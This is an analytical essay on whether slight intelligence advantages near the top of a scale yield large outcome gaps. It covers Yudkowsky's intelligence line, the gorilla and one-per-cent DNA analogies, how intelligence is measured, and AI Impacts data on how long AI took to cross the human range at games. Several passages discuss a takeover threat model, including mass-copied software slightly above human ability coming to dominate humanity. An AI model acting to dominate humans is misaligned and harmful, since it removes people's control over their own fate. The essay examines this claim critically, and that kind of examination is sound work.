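# Whether Small Differences in Intelligence Near the Top of a Scale Produce Large Differences in Outcome

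## The claim and the picture behind it

Gorillas and chimpanzees are among the most intelligent animals on Earth, and their survival depends on human decisions. Great apes use tools, exercise self-control and recognise themselves in a mirror. Yet the International Union for Conservation of Nature classes every great ape species as endangered or critically endangered, according to Inside Climate News' *The Global Mining Boom Puts African Great Apes at Greater Risk*.

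Human decisions can also save gorillas, which have no part in making them. In 2026 the IUCN released its first Green Status Assessment of the eastern gorilla, which reviews how close the species is to full recovery. Solarz (2026), in *A New IUCN Green Status Assessment on the Eastern Gorilla*, reported both an urgent decline and a way to reverse it. Mountain gorillas, one of the two subspecies, have grown in number after long and intensive conservation work. Jessi Junker, who led the assessment, said in an announcement from the Senckenberg natural history museum that conservation had "made the difference between survival and extinction in some regions".

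Many writers attribute this situation to intelligence, and some conclude more generally that a slight advantage in intelligence near the top of the scale can determine who dominates and who needs protection. This conclusion matters most to people who expect machines to become more intelligent than humans.

Several terms in that lesson need defining. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task, as distinct from an agent's knowledge, tools or authority. Power is the ability, from any source, to change one's surroundings, including the situation of other agents. A hunter with a rifle has power over a gorilla even if the hunter could never have designed the rifle. An outcome gap is the difference between two agents' results, whether in wins, income, discoveries, territory or survival. Dominance is a lasting position in which one group's choices decide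 another group's fate. Protection means moral or legal limits on what others may do to a being, and it can coexist with dominance, as it does in humans' treatment of mountain gorillas.

### Yudkowsky's drawing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, drew the picture behind much of this reasoning. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* presents two horizontal lines. The first shows intelligence as people meet it in everyday life, with the "village idiot" at the left end and Albert Einstein at the right. The second starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, then places the village idiot and Einstein next to each other. All four sit towards the left, and the line continues far past any human.

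Yudkowsky argued mainly from anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ only by "engine tweaks". He wrote that the distance between them is "tiny, in the space of brain designs", while the distance from either to a chimpanzee is large. A chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. He imagined such things as a Jupiter brain, a hypothetical computer the size of a planet, far to the right on the scale.

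The problem with the anatomical argument is that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, as a commenter pointed out at Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared. If sharing these parts put two minds close together, a mouse's mind would be close to Einstein's. Yudkowsky needs a difference in design that separates chimpanzees from all humans but not humans from one another. Such a difference may well exist, but his list of brain parts does not identify it.

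Cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the spacing when he saw the drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of artificial intelligence. "I think Einstein should be way off on the right," he said. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had read science fiction about planet-sized minds at twelve, and he thought people who had not would naturally see Einstein as the top of the scale. He admitted that arguing from fiction is a fallacy. He also credited Carl Shulman with noticing that some academics seem to imagine a different scale, on which the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot, the average human, the college professor and Einstein are evenly spaced.

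The quarrel also has a less personal explanation. Anna Salamon, commenting on the essay, suggested that minds could be placed on a scale by how much design work they require or by how much they can accomplish. The step from chimpanzee to human is far larger than any step between humans when measured by design work, since evolution took immensely longer over it. She thought this was less obvious when measured by accomplishment. A reply in the same thread, apparently from Yudkowsky, granted that these are different scales but doubted that they would diverge very far. He wrote that his subject was the "generator" that produces accomplishments. If two clones of Einstein had the same education up to the age of 23, and one was then locked in an asylum while the other did physics, the free one would look far more intelligent judging by achievements, even though the two minds are the same.

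That example is a good guard against inferring intelligence directly from results. But it does not settle where Einstein belongs on the line, because the line has no unit and so its distances have no fixed size. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of progress in AI, rejects the tight cluster. The group judges the human range to be large compared with the space below it on tasks that people care about. The paper also describes another inference people make from the drawing. If little design work separates the village idiot from Einstein, a machine that improves steadily should pass through the whole human range very quickly. That prediction is about the speed of progress and does not cover what happens once the machine is past the human range.

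### Gorillas and the one per cent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the ape comparison its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that humans owe their dominant position to their brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, human fate would depend on the machines in the same way.

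Bostrom describes a small change in the brain that produced a large difference in intelligence. In his opening chapter he credits the rise of humans to upright posture, opposable thumbs and "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization". He says these minor changes led to "a great leap in cognitive ability". On his account, the gap in ability between humans and gorillas is large, so the large gap in outcome is not surprising.

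The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson makes the ability gap small. He has told his version many times, including step by step in StarTalk's *Cosmic Queries*, an episode of his radio show. Humans and chimpanzees differ in about one per cent of their DNA. Tyson suggests that the difference in brain power is perhaps just as small, though humans think of themselves as vastly superior, and that fishing for termites with a chosen stick is not so far from building the Hubble telescope. The cleverest chimpanzees in laboratories stack boxes to reach a banana and learn some rudimentary signs, which human toddlers can also do. He then imagines beings one per cent beyond humans in the same direction, whose toddlers would match the cleverest people alive. If these beings saw Stephen Hawking doing astrophysics in his head, they would be reminded of their own preschoolers. They would put a toddler's sonnet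 on the refrigerator and find it cute when a toddler derived the principles of calculus.

Tyson offers this as speculation, and he allows one objection, that human knowledge accumulates from one generation to the next. The argument is flawed because a toddler has the same genome as the adult it grows into. The gap in ability that Tyson attributes to a one per cent difference in DNA therefore also appears without any difference in DNA.

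Tyson's argument also conflicts with Yudkowsky's drawing, although people often cite the two together. The drawing makes the human range look narrow by placing chimpanzees far from humans, whereas Tyson's argument requires the gap between the two species to be small. Ian Mullen, introducing a 2017 episode in StarTalk's *Neil Tyson Explores the World of Primates*, raised the possibility that the difference in DNA produces different categories of intelligence, in which case the two species cannot be placed on one line.

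### What a percentage of DNA measures

The American Museum of Natural History, in *DNA*, gives the shared portion as 98.8 per cent. Geneticists get such a figure by lining up corresponding stretches of the two genomes and counting the chemical letters that differ, about one in every hundred. This method leaves out DNA that cannot be lined up. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, found that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in their comparisons, partly because repetitive DNA is still hard to align.

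The biologist Jerry Coyne explains in *Human and chimp genome comparison* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025) that similarity drops to about 85 per cent when the count includes insertions, duplications and rearrangements. In one illustration there, a single mutation reverses 11 letters in a strip of 34, and the measured similarity falls to about 68 per cent. Coyne stresses that chimpanzees and bonobos remain the closest living relatives of humans by either method. Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* reports that chimpanzees differ among themselves by up to 9 per cent by the more inclusive count. The geneticist Svante Pääbo told Cohen, in *Relative Differences* (2007), that he saw no way to calculate a single number, and called the matter "a political and social and cultural thing".

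Even if Pääbo and his colleagues had agreed on a number, it would not measure intelligence. One per cent of three billion letters is some 30 million differences, and their effects vary, with some doing nothing. One small difference makes human red blood cells vulnerable to a malaria parasite that chimpanzee cells resist, according to the American Museum of Natural History. That difference has no bearing on intelligence. Others are in the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off, where a small change can greatly alter a trait. Any two people differ in about 0.1 per cent of their DNA, or three million letters, yet they may be equally intelligent.

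Rodents show more clearly that DNA distance does not track distance in intelligence. *The Genetics of Humanness*, from CARTA, a research centre on human origins, reports that a mouse and a rat differ at about 17 of every 100 DNA letters. If DNA distance did track intelligence, mice and rats would differ in intelligence many times more than chimpanzees and humans do. The same source reports that the human and chimpanzee lines have each changed by about the same amount since their common ancestor, yet only the human line produced a species that builds telescopes. "One per cent beyond" also doesn't specify a direction, since a creature that differs from humans in one per cent of its DNA could be much more intelligent than humans or, like the chimpanzee, less intelligent.

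Genetics does support the claim that a few DNA changes in the right places can have big effects on a body or a brain. But comparing genomes can't settle the separate question of whether a small difference in intelligence has big effects on who wins, earns more or survives.

### Three claims in one picture

The drawing and the ape comparison combine three claims. The narrow-range claim is that the difference in ability between the least and most able humans is small compared with the gap between humans and other species. The disproportion claim is that near the top of the scale, when resources are equal, outcomes differ by far more than ability does. The dominance claim is that anything slightly more intelligent than the most able humans would come to dominate them. Each claim could be true while the other two are false, though people tend to accept or reject all three together.

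On a hypothetical scale of ability, chimpanzees score 20 and all humans fall in a narrow range between 95 and 100. If results are proportional to ability, the most able person gets only about 5 per cent more than the least able, and a newcomer at 101 gets 1 per cent more than the most able person, margins too small for either to dominate.

If humans ranged from 20 to 100, with chimpanzees at 10, and competed in winner-take-all tournaments, a player at 100 would win all the prize money and a player at 99 would win none. Outcomes near the top would then be far out of proportion to ability. But the winner would gain no control over the loser's life, and a newcomer at 101 would likewise gain only the title and the money.

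Yudkowsky's apparent reply at Overcoming Bias includes a thought experiment that shows such disproportion can be ordinary. Suppose a virus killed so many people of high IQ that the whole distribution of ability shifted downwards. The next generation would still have physicists, but some of them would be people who would have managed a McDonald's in the old world. Schools would have identified them early as the bright children and taught them accordingly. In a cleverer world, Einstein might have been the slow child in class and ended up as a janitor. Careers in this story depend on how people rank against their peers, so a wide gap between two careers is poor evidence of a wide gap in ability.

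The newcomers could dominate even if the human range were wide and each worker's results rose only in proportion to ability. The newcomers at 101 could be software, with each copy having a 1 per cent advantage over the ablest human. If anyone who built one could run a hundred million copies that acted together, the copies might well decide what happens to everyone else. They would be able to do so because there were so many of them, and a hundred million copies at 99 would do nearly as well.

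The comparison between humans and apes is strong evidence that some gap between species can end in dominance. It is evidence that a slight gap is enough only if the difference in intelligence really was slight, or if a slight difference grew into a large advantage by some other route. Intelligence also has to have caused the dominance, and power can come from numbers, weapons and organisation as well. A press account of Bostrom's argument on the website of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford, describes a slight difference that grew. It calls human brains "slightly more sophisticated" than those of gorillas and credits millennia of tool-making, from sharp sticks to guns, with compounding the advantage. If that is right, a person who met a gorilla before any of those tools existed would have had a slightly better brain but been much weaker physically.

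## What "small" means on an intelligence scale

The disproportion claim compares the size of a gap in ability with the size of a gap in outcome. Outcomes often have units, such as games won, discoveries made or dollars earned, but ability has no agreed unit, and most intelligence scales give only a rank order.

### Order and distance

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only the order. The runner in second place beat the runner in third, but the margin could be a tenth of a second or ten minutes. Celsius temperature is an interval scale, on which equal distances stand for equal differences, so warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as warming from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water rather than the lowest possible temperature. Length has a true zero, which makes it a ratio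 scale, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that most measures of ability give little more than a rank order. If one person answers six out of ten questions correctly on a maths test and another answers four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call that person 50 per cent better. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes a similar point about FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems for AI models. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores don't show how much better.

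IQ also comes from rank, though it looks more exact. In the classical method, test makers add up a person's correct answers, find where the total ranks in a large sample, and convert that rank into a position on a bell curve. By convention, the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. The top scorer in the sample would have the same IQ whether they beat the runner-up by two questions or twenty.

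A 15-point step therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of ability. Someone who moves from 100 to 115 overtakes about 34 people in every hundred, while someone who moves from 130 to 145 overtakes about two. The bell curve can't show whether the two steps are equal gains in problem-solving, because the test makers chose the curve. Lewis calls their equality "literally true by stipulation". An IQ of 150 also doesn't mean that someone is 50% more intelligent than average, because the test makers could have set the average at zero.

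### The same people in different units

Suppose one theorist holds that researchers differ enormously in ability and that their discoveries rise in proportion to it, while another holds that researchers differ only slightly but that discoveries rise very steeply with ability. These can be the same theory expressed in different units, which is the reparametrization argument.

The table gives an example with four imaginary researchers. The second column of numbers is the base-10 logarithm of the first, so 1,000,000 (10^6) becomes 6.

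| Researcher | Ability in the first units | Ability in the second units | Discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1,000,000 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Ben | 2,000,000 | 6.3 | 2 |
| Cleo | 4,000,000 | 6.6 | 4 |
| Dev | 8,000,000 | 6.9 | 8 |

Dev makes eight times as many discoveries as Ana, and is eight times as able in the first units but only 15 per cent more able in the second. The first theorist's rule is that discoveries equal ability in the first units divided by 1,000,000. The second theorist's is that they equal 10^(s − 6), where s is the ability score in the second units. Both rules give the same number for every researcher, so no count of discoveries could be evidence for one rule over the other.

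Hofstadter and Yudkowsky could likewise have agreed on every fact about Einstein and the village idiot and drawn different pictures only because they had different units in mind.

The choice of unit matters even more for a hypothetical mind slightly beyond the ablest human. A newcomer 10 per cent more able than Dev in the first units would score 8,800,000 and make about nine discoveries. One 10 per cent more able in the second units would score about 7.6 and make about 39.

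Some facts stay true under any relabelling that keeps the order. Dev is still the most able of the four and still makes eight times as many discoveries as Ana. We can also still compare two outcomes with each other. If Dev earns only twice Ana's salary, discoveries rise more steeply with ability than salaries do, whatever units we use for ability.

Physicists have a reason to prefer their temperature scale, because thermodynamics connects temperature with heat and energy. They therefore don't treat the size of a temperature difference as a matter of taste, even though anyone can relabel temperature with a logarithm too. Lewis suggests that a future theory might do the same for intelligence as thermodynamics does for temperature. Until then, a claim that a difference in ability is small needs a unit defined by something outside the scale, and there are several candidates.

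### Winning odds

The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, takes its unit from the results of games. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the higher-rated player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64. The stronger player should therefore take about 64 per cent of the points. A gap of 200 gives 76 per cent and a gap of 400 gives 91 per cent. As far as the formula fits the results, 100 points mean the same thing between beginners as between masters, which a 15-point step in IQ does not.

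Elo ratings are logarithms of playing strength as defined in the Bradley-Terry model, a related statistical model in which the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds of winning. A player rated 2800 has a rating less than 4 per cent higher than a player rated 2700, but a strength 78 per cent greater. Either comparison describes the same forecast, a 64 per cent chance that the higher-rated player wins. Because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, the forecast is the meaningful measure of the gap between the players.

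That meaning does not extend far beyond contests. In Lewis's example, one AI model beats another at competitive programming 99.9 per cent of the time. Those odds are about 1,000 to 1, but the winner is not necessarily a thousand times better at writing software. Luck also matters more in some games than in others. The stronger tennis player wins more reliably than the stronger football team, so equal rating gaps in two sports need not reflect equal gaps in skill.

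Item response theory extends the same mathematics to tests by treating each question as an opponent. The research group Epoch AI uses it to combine many benchmarks, standard tests for AI models, into a single capabilities index. The method assumes that scores on every benchmark rise with ability along the same S-shaped curve, which can be shifted or stretched for each benchmark. Lewis objects that other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. On Lewis's account, part of that speedup could come from the benchmarks, because newer ones may cover a wider or narrower range of ability than older ones.

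The spacing changes drastically on another popular measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes successfully half the time. Lewis points out that if ability rises in proportion to time horizon, the step between Anthropic's successive models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is larger than all the progress before it. Progress looks much steadier on Epoch's index. Lewis regards the two graphs as essentially the same graph with a different vertical axis.

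### Questions that few people can answer

Another approach starts from the difficulty of tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a set of 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and its written descriptions end with a category for 5 and above. OpenAI's GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the question's other demands are lower.

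Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues note that filling the test with repeats of the hardest questions would bring this percentage below 40 but leave the model's ability score at 4.3. Unlike an IQ, the ability score doesn't depend on how other test-takers perform.

The levels are spaced by how many people can answer a question at each one, roughly one in 10^(l − 1) at level l. That is one in 100 people at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. Zhou and colleagues based this rule on education statistics and applied it as a rule of thumb to every scale. They treat the results as ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3.

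That reading is too generous if the population anchor alone fixes the spacing. Counting the people who can answer a question is another way of using rank, and making each level ten times rarer is a convention, like the bell curve for IQ. If everyone above a certain IQ could answer a question and nobody below it could, raising the cut-off from 100 to 115 would reduce the share who succeed from one in two to about one in six, which is half an ADeLe level. Raising it from 130 to 145 would reduce the share from about one in 44 to one in 740, which is 1.2 levels. Equal steps in IQ are therefore unequal in ADeLe, though both scales rank the same people.

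Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tested whether each step up a level, on every scale, cuts the share of people who can answer a question by a factor of ten. They took human results from school and reasoning tests and used language models to estimate how the whole world's population would do. The share fell by a factor of about 32 per level for volume (the amount of work in a task) and about 5 for knowledge. For comprehension the factor was about 1, so people found questions rated a level higher barely more difficult. These factors are rough, since the world figures are estimates and some abilities had few difficult questions, but they are evidence against treating a one-level lead in knowledge and a one-level lead in attention as equal advantages.

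Zhou and colleagues used ADeLe's levels to predict which new questions a model would answer correctly, and on unfamiliar tasks their predictions were better than those from the other methods they tried. This use does not depend on the ratio claim. A gap between two models then means that there are questions one will probably get right and the other will probably get wrong.

### Development effort

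Anna Salamon suggests placing minds on the scale by the design work they require, which would give a unit in years or labour. People who follow AI already use calendar time this way, as in the title of the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two*. A commenter there quotes figures from Anthropic, whose best models had gained about 13.6 points a year on a capability index. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about one point above that trend, equal to roughly four weeks of progress.

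The same gain in ability measures smaller in this unit when developers work faster. If a company doubles its staff and computing power, the gain may take half the time. Evolutionary time is also a flawed measure because a lineage can spend millions of years changing its teeth or its immune system. Development effort is a reasonable unit for forecasting how long AI will take to pass through human skill levels, but it does not measure how much an agent can do with that ability.

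### Reward across all environments

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a universal measure of intelligence in 2007 that depends on neither a human population nor a developer's schedule. They imagine an agent acting in every environment that a computer could simulate and collecting rewards in each. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all the environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

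Scores are measured in expected reward, so the distances between them are meaningful once the weights are fixed. But each environment's weight depends on the length of the shortest program that describes it, which varies with the programming language, and changing the language can reverse the order of two agents. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market. One agent has an expected reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the market, and a rival has 0.4 and 0.8. In a language where the maze takes 3 bits and the market 5, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the first agent scores 0.119 and its rival 0.075. In a language where the lengths are swapped, the first agent scores 0.053 and its rival 0.113.

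The weighting also makes some differences small by design. Perfect performance in a single environment of 100 bits adds at most 2^(−100) to an agent's score, even if physicists make their discoveries in that environment.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes a prototype of a practical test built on related ideas. Researchers gave the same exercises to humans and to simple learning algorithms, and the humans did not clearly outperform the algorithms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this as a sign that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. They listed several possible reasons, including a narrow range of environments and the absence of social behaviour.

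### Whether one line is enough

Every unit so far assumes that agents can be placed on a single scale, or on one scale for each ability. The best evidence for a single scale is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Statisticians look for such a factor by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this sum typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human tests.

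AI models show the same pattern, often more strongly. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 language models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

The high figures for AI partly reflect its rapid progress. Early models did badly on everything and later ones did well on everything, so any two benchmarks correlate in a sample that includes both early and later models. Krakauer also notes that models share much of their training data and that companies train them to do well on known benchmarks. When he divided the models by period and used four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92 per cent in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. The 64 per cent figure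 comes from only four models, too few to confirm a real change.

Another limitation of the statistical method, the ADeLe Team explains, is that it detects only abilities that vary within the sample. If every model in a generation has a certain ability, or every model lacks it, that ability will not appear as a factor. This helps explain why some studies of language models have found one factor and others have found two or three.

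The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise a more basic objection to the single line in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and an agent can handle some well and others poorly. Combining them into one score requires weights, and they argue that no single set of weights is best. If one set gives a system a score of 3.56, another equally plausible set will give it a very different score. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem, because the choice of programming language can change how it ranks agents.

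Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman performance on some tasks with errors that few people would make. An image classifier may identify thousands of objects but mislabel a picture after a change that people can't see. They conclude that one such error doesn't show that a machine has low general intelligence, and that a high IQ score doesn't show that it has broad ability. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give an early example of the second point, a very small program that nobody would call intelligent but that scored relatively well on many IQ tests in 2003.

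Some researchers would replace the ranking with a profile. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose describing each AI system by several traits, including how well its confidence matches its accuracy and how easily users can sway it. Many of these traits concern trustworthiness more than intelligence, so Zhou and colleagues' ability profiles are more relevant here. In their example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. A system with abilities of 1, 5, 2 and 0 would probably succeed, although its total is lower (8 against 9).

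Defenders of the single line can reply that such lopsided profiles are unusual because different tasks share subtasks. A lawyer and an engineer both have to read closely, keep track of several facts, plan ahead and notice mistakes. Anyone who gets better at these skills will get better at both jobs, so abilities that look separate will improve together.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a version of this idea in 1916, which a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose each of ten tests draws equally on 100 small mental processes that vary independently from person to person, and any two tests share 50 of them. The correlation between any two tests is then 50/100, or 0.5. For ten tests that all correlate at 0.5, the main factor captures (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 of the variation, or 55 per cent. That is within the human range, although nobody in the example has a single underlying capacity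 called general intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) likewise points out that the statistics are consistent with a common cause but do not rule out other explanations.

Because different tasks share subtasks, it is reasonable to rank agents that do those tasks in similar ways. This reasoning is weaker for comparisons across species, or across machines that reach the same answers by different methods. A language model may not need the subtasks that link two skills in people, so its strength in one skill is less reliable evidence of strength in the other.

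Two very different agents can still be ranked securely if one is at least as good as the other at everything and better at something. Any set of positive weights will put that agent ahead, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. If one agent scores 10 and 3 on two abilities and another scores 5 and 2, the first agent's total is about twice the second's when the first ability gets 90 per cent of the weight, but only about 60 per cent higher when the second ability does.

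## How wide the human range is

If Yudkowsky's drawing is right about development effort, AI should go quickly from low human performance to the highest. Computers have passed the best humans at several tasks, so we can check this prediction.

### Board games and photographs

In its first survey of such cases, AI Impacts estimated that chess programs took about forty years to climb from an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800, the level of a world champion. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. Draughts (checkers) programs took about forty years, from 1952, when one could challenge a respectable amateur, to 1994, when Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player in history.

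The group later looked at each game more closely, and most of the estimates grew. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures from 1957, when a program seems to have reached a beginner's rating of 800, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, a rating no human has matched. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not establish a higher rating. The early evidence is weak, since the 1957 figure comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Another graph puts a program above 1000 in about 1950, which would make the human range look even wider.

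| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner level | Years from beginner to the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 (1957–2006) |
| Draughts | about 4 | about 38 (1956–1994) |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 (before 1987–2017) |
| Classifying photographs | over 14 | 3 (2012–2015) |

The chess figures are nearly the opposite of what the drawing implies. The first complete chess program may already have played like a beginner, so programs had almost no distance to climb below the human range, but they spent half a century inside it. Their progress within that range was not unusually fast. They gained about 43 rating points a year as they rose from 800 to 2902, and about 47 a year from 2006 to July 2020, when the best engine was rated 3558.

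*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives rougher dates. Nobody recorded how well the 1956 program played, and Chinook won the 1994 title because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew with an illness after six draws. AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, according to AI Impacts (2020).

Go programs took decades to progress from beginner to champion level. They were already better than human beginners in the 1980s, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. To anyone who had ignored the earlier programs, machines seemed to jump from amateur to champion in six months.

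Of the cases AI Impacts collected, image recognition best supports Yudkowsky. The task is to name what a picture from the ImageNet collection shows, with five guesses allowed. Five untrained people tried it for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) and got between 74 and 89 per cent right. A program reached about 85 per cent in 2012. By 2015 another had reached 95.5 per cent, slightly better than the 94.9 per cent of a person who had practised on hundreds of images. But hardly anyone seriously practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories, whereas millions of people play chess and a few devote their lives to it. The best human score at ImageNet may therefore be well below what people could achieve, and programs may need more than three years to cross the full human range.

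### The distance to perfect chess

Crossing times show how far the best humans are from beginners, but not how far they are from the best possible performance. The philosopher Magnus Vinding compares the two distances for chess in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. An early beginner has a rating of about 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3600. Carlsen would then be about 700 points below perfect play and more than 2,500 above the beginner. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a scale that puts Einstein just above the village idiot, with a vast space beyond.

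The figure of 3600 agrees with a calculation by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, who rated players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. The engine Rybka 3 assigned a value to each reasonable move in a large set of positions, and Regan estimated how much value players at each level gave up on average by choosing worse moves. The average error was 0.0883 for players rated 2200 and 0.0572 for those rated 2700. A straight line fitted to such figures gives

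rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error,

so a player who never erred would have a rating of 3571. Regan also offered a check that needs no engine. If a player rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and loses the rest, the player's expected score is 0.01. The Elo formula turns that into a gap of about 800 points, which again puts perfection at about 3600.

Both routes have a weak point. The first defines an error as a disagreement with Rybka 3, an engine much weaker than later ones. The second depends on a guess about how often a player rated 2800 could draw against perfect play. If that player could draw only one game in 500, the same formula would put perfection at about 4000.

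Engines have since passed 3600 on several rating lists. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) puts the program Lc0 at 3610, the first on that list to pass 3600. Chessdom's *New record* reports a rating of 3707 for Stockfish, the leading engine, on a computer championship's list. Stefan Pohl (2026) gives 3905 to Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, and 3920 to a test version from November. Engines are still improving; the Stockfish developers measured a gain of up to 44 points over the previous version.

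These numbers are less direct evidence against Vinding than they seem, because they are no longer on the human scale. Engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines, and whoever compiles a list chooses where to fix its level. Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks realistic engine ratings on the human scale no longer exist. He also starts games from lopsided openings to reduce draws, which can change the rating gaps between engines. His list rates Stockfish 18 at 3875. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the same program at 4093 in one variant of chess and 3829 in another.

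In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), Frederic Friedel, a founder of the chess software company ChessBase, puts the ceiling on chess Elo ratings at about 4000. He reasons that chess is a draw with best play, so a strong enough player can always avoid losing, and no opponent can gain rating points by beating it. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but the figure of 4000 is his estimate.

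If the ceiling were 4000, Carlsen would be 1,118 points from perfection and 2,582 from the beginner. The ceiling would have to be above 5,400 for him to be closer to the beginner than to perfection. Vinding's main point therefore holds even if the true ceiling is well above 3600. His narrower claim, that the best human is about as far from perfection as from an "expert" rated 2000 to 2199, depends much more on the figure of 3600.

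However, this ceiling is a feature of chess, not of intelligence. Two perfect players would draw every game even if one of them understood the positions far better. Mathematics has no known equivalent of a perfect game, so Carlsen's place near the top of the chess scale is weak evidence of how much room there is above the best mathematicians.

### Better and worse copies of one design

Yudkowsky is right that human brains are very similar, which makes the board game results puzzling, since moving from one brain to another would seem to take little engineering. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argued that this inference fails because the smartest humans may be better copies of the same design rather than better designs.

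Grace asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank. It already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, and a mechanic could fix it in an afternoon. An enthusiast building a car from scratch sees the slow ones and concludes that, once the home-made car reaches two miles per hour, it will soon be very fast. But engineers took about two centuries to get from the first car that managed two miles per hour to a rocket car. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's, and that AI passed the level of a dead human long ago without then quickly surpassing living humans.

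Evolution is a reason to expect brains of the same design to differ in quality. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them. The variation that remains depends on how often mutations occur, how much harm they do and how strongly selection favours intelligence. None of these need depend on how hard it is to design a better brain. So a population would contain people of widely different ability whether improving on the most able was easy or nearly impossible.

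Grace allows that human variation would be informative if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain. Without evidence of such a link, her argument implies that the similarity of human brains doesn't show whether a machine will cross the human range quickly or slowly.

The blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's drawing convincing until he saw the board-game data. His 2017 Slate Star Codex post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, compares several ways to reconcile the two. He thought harmful mutations could explain why humans vary but would not solve the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him immensely larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

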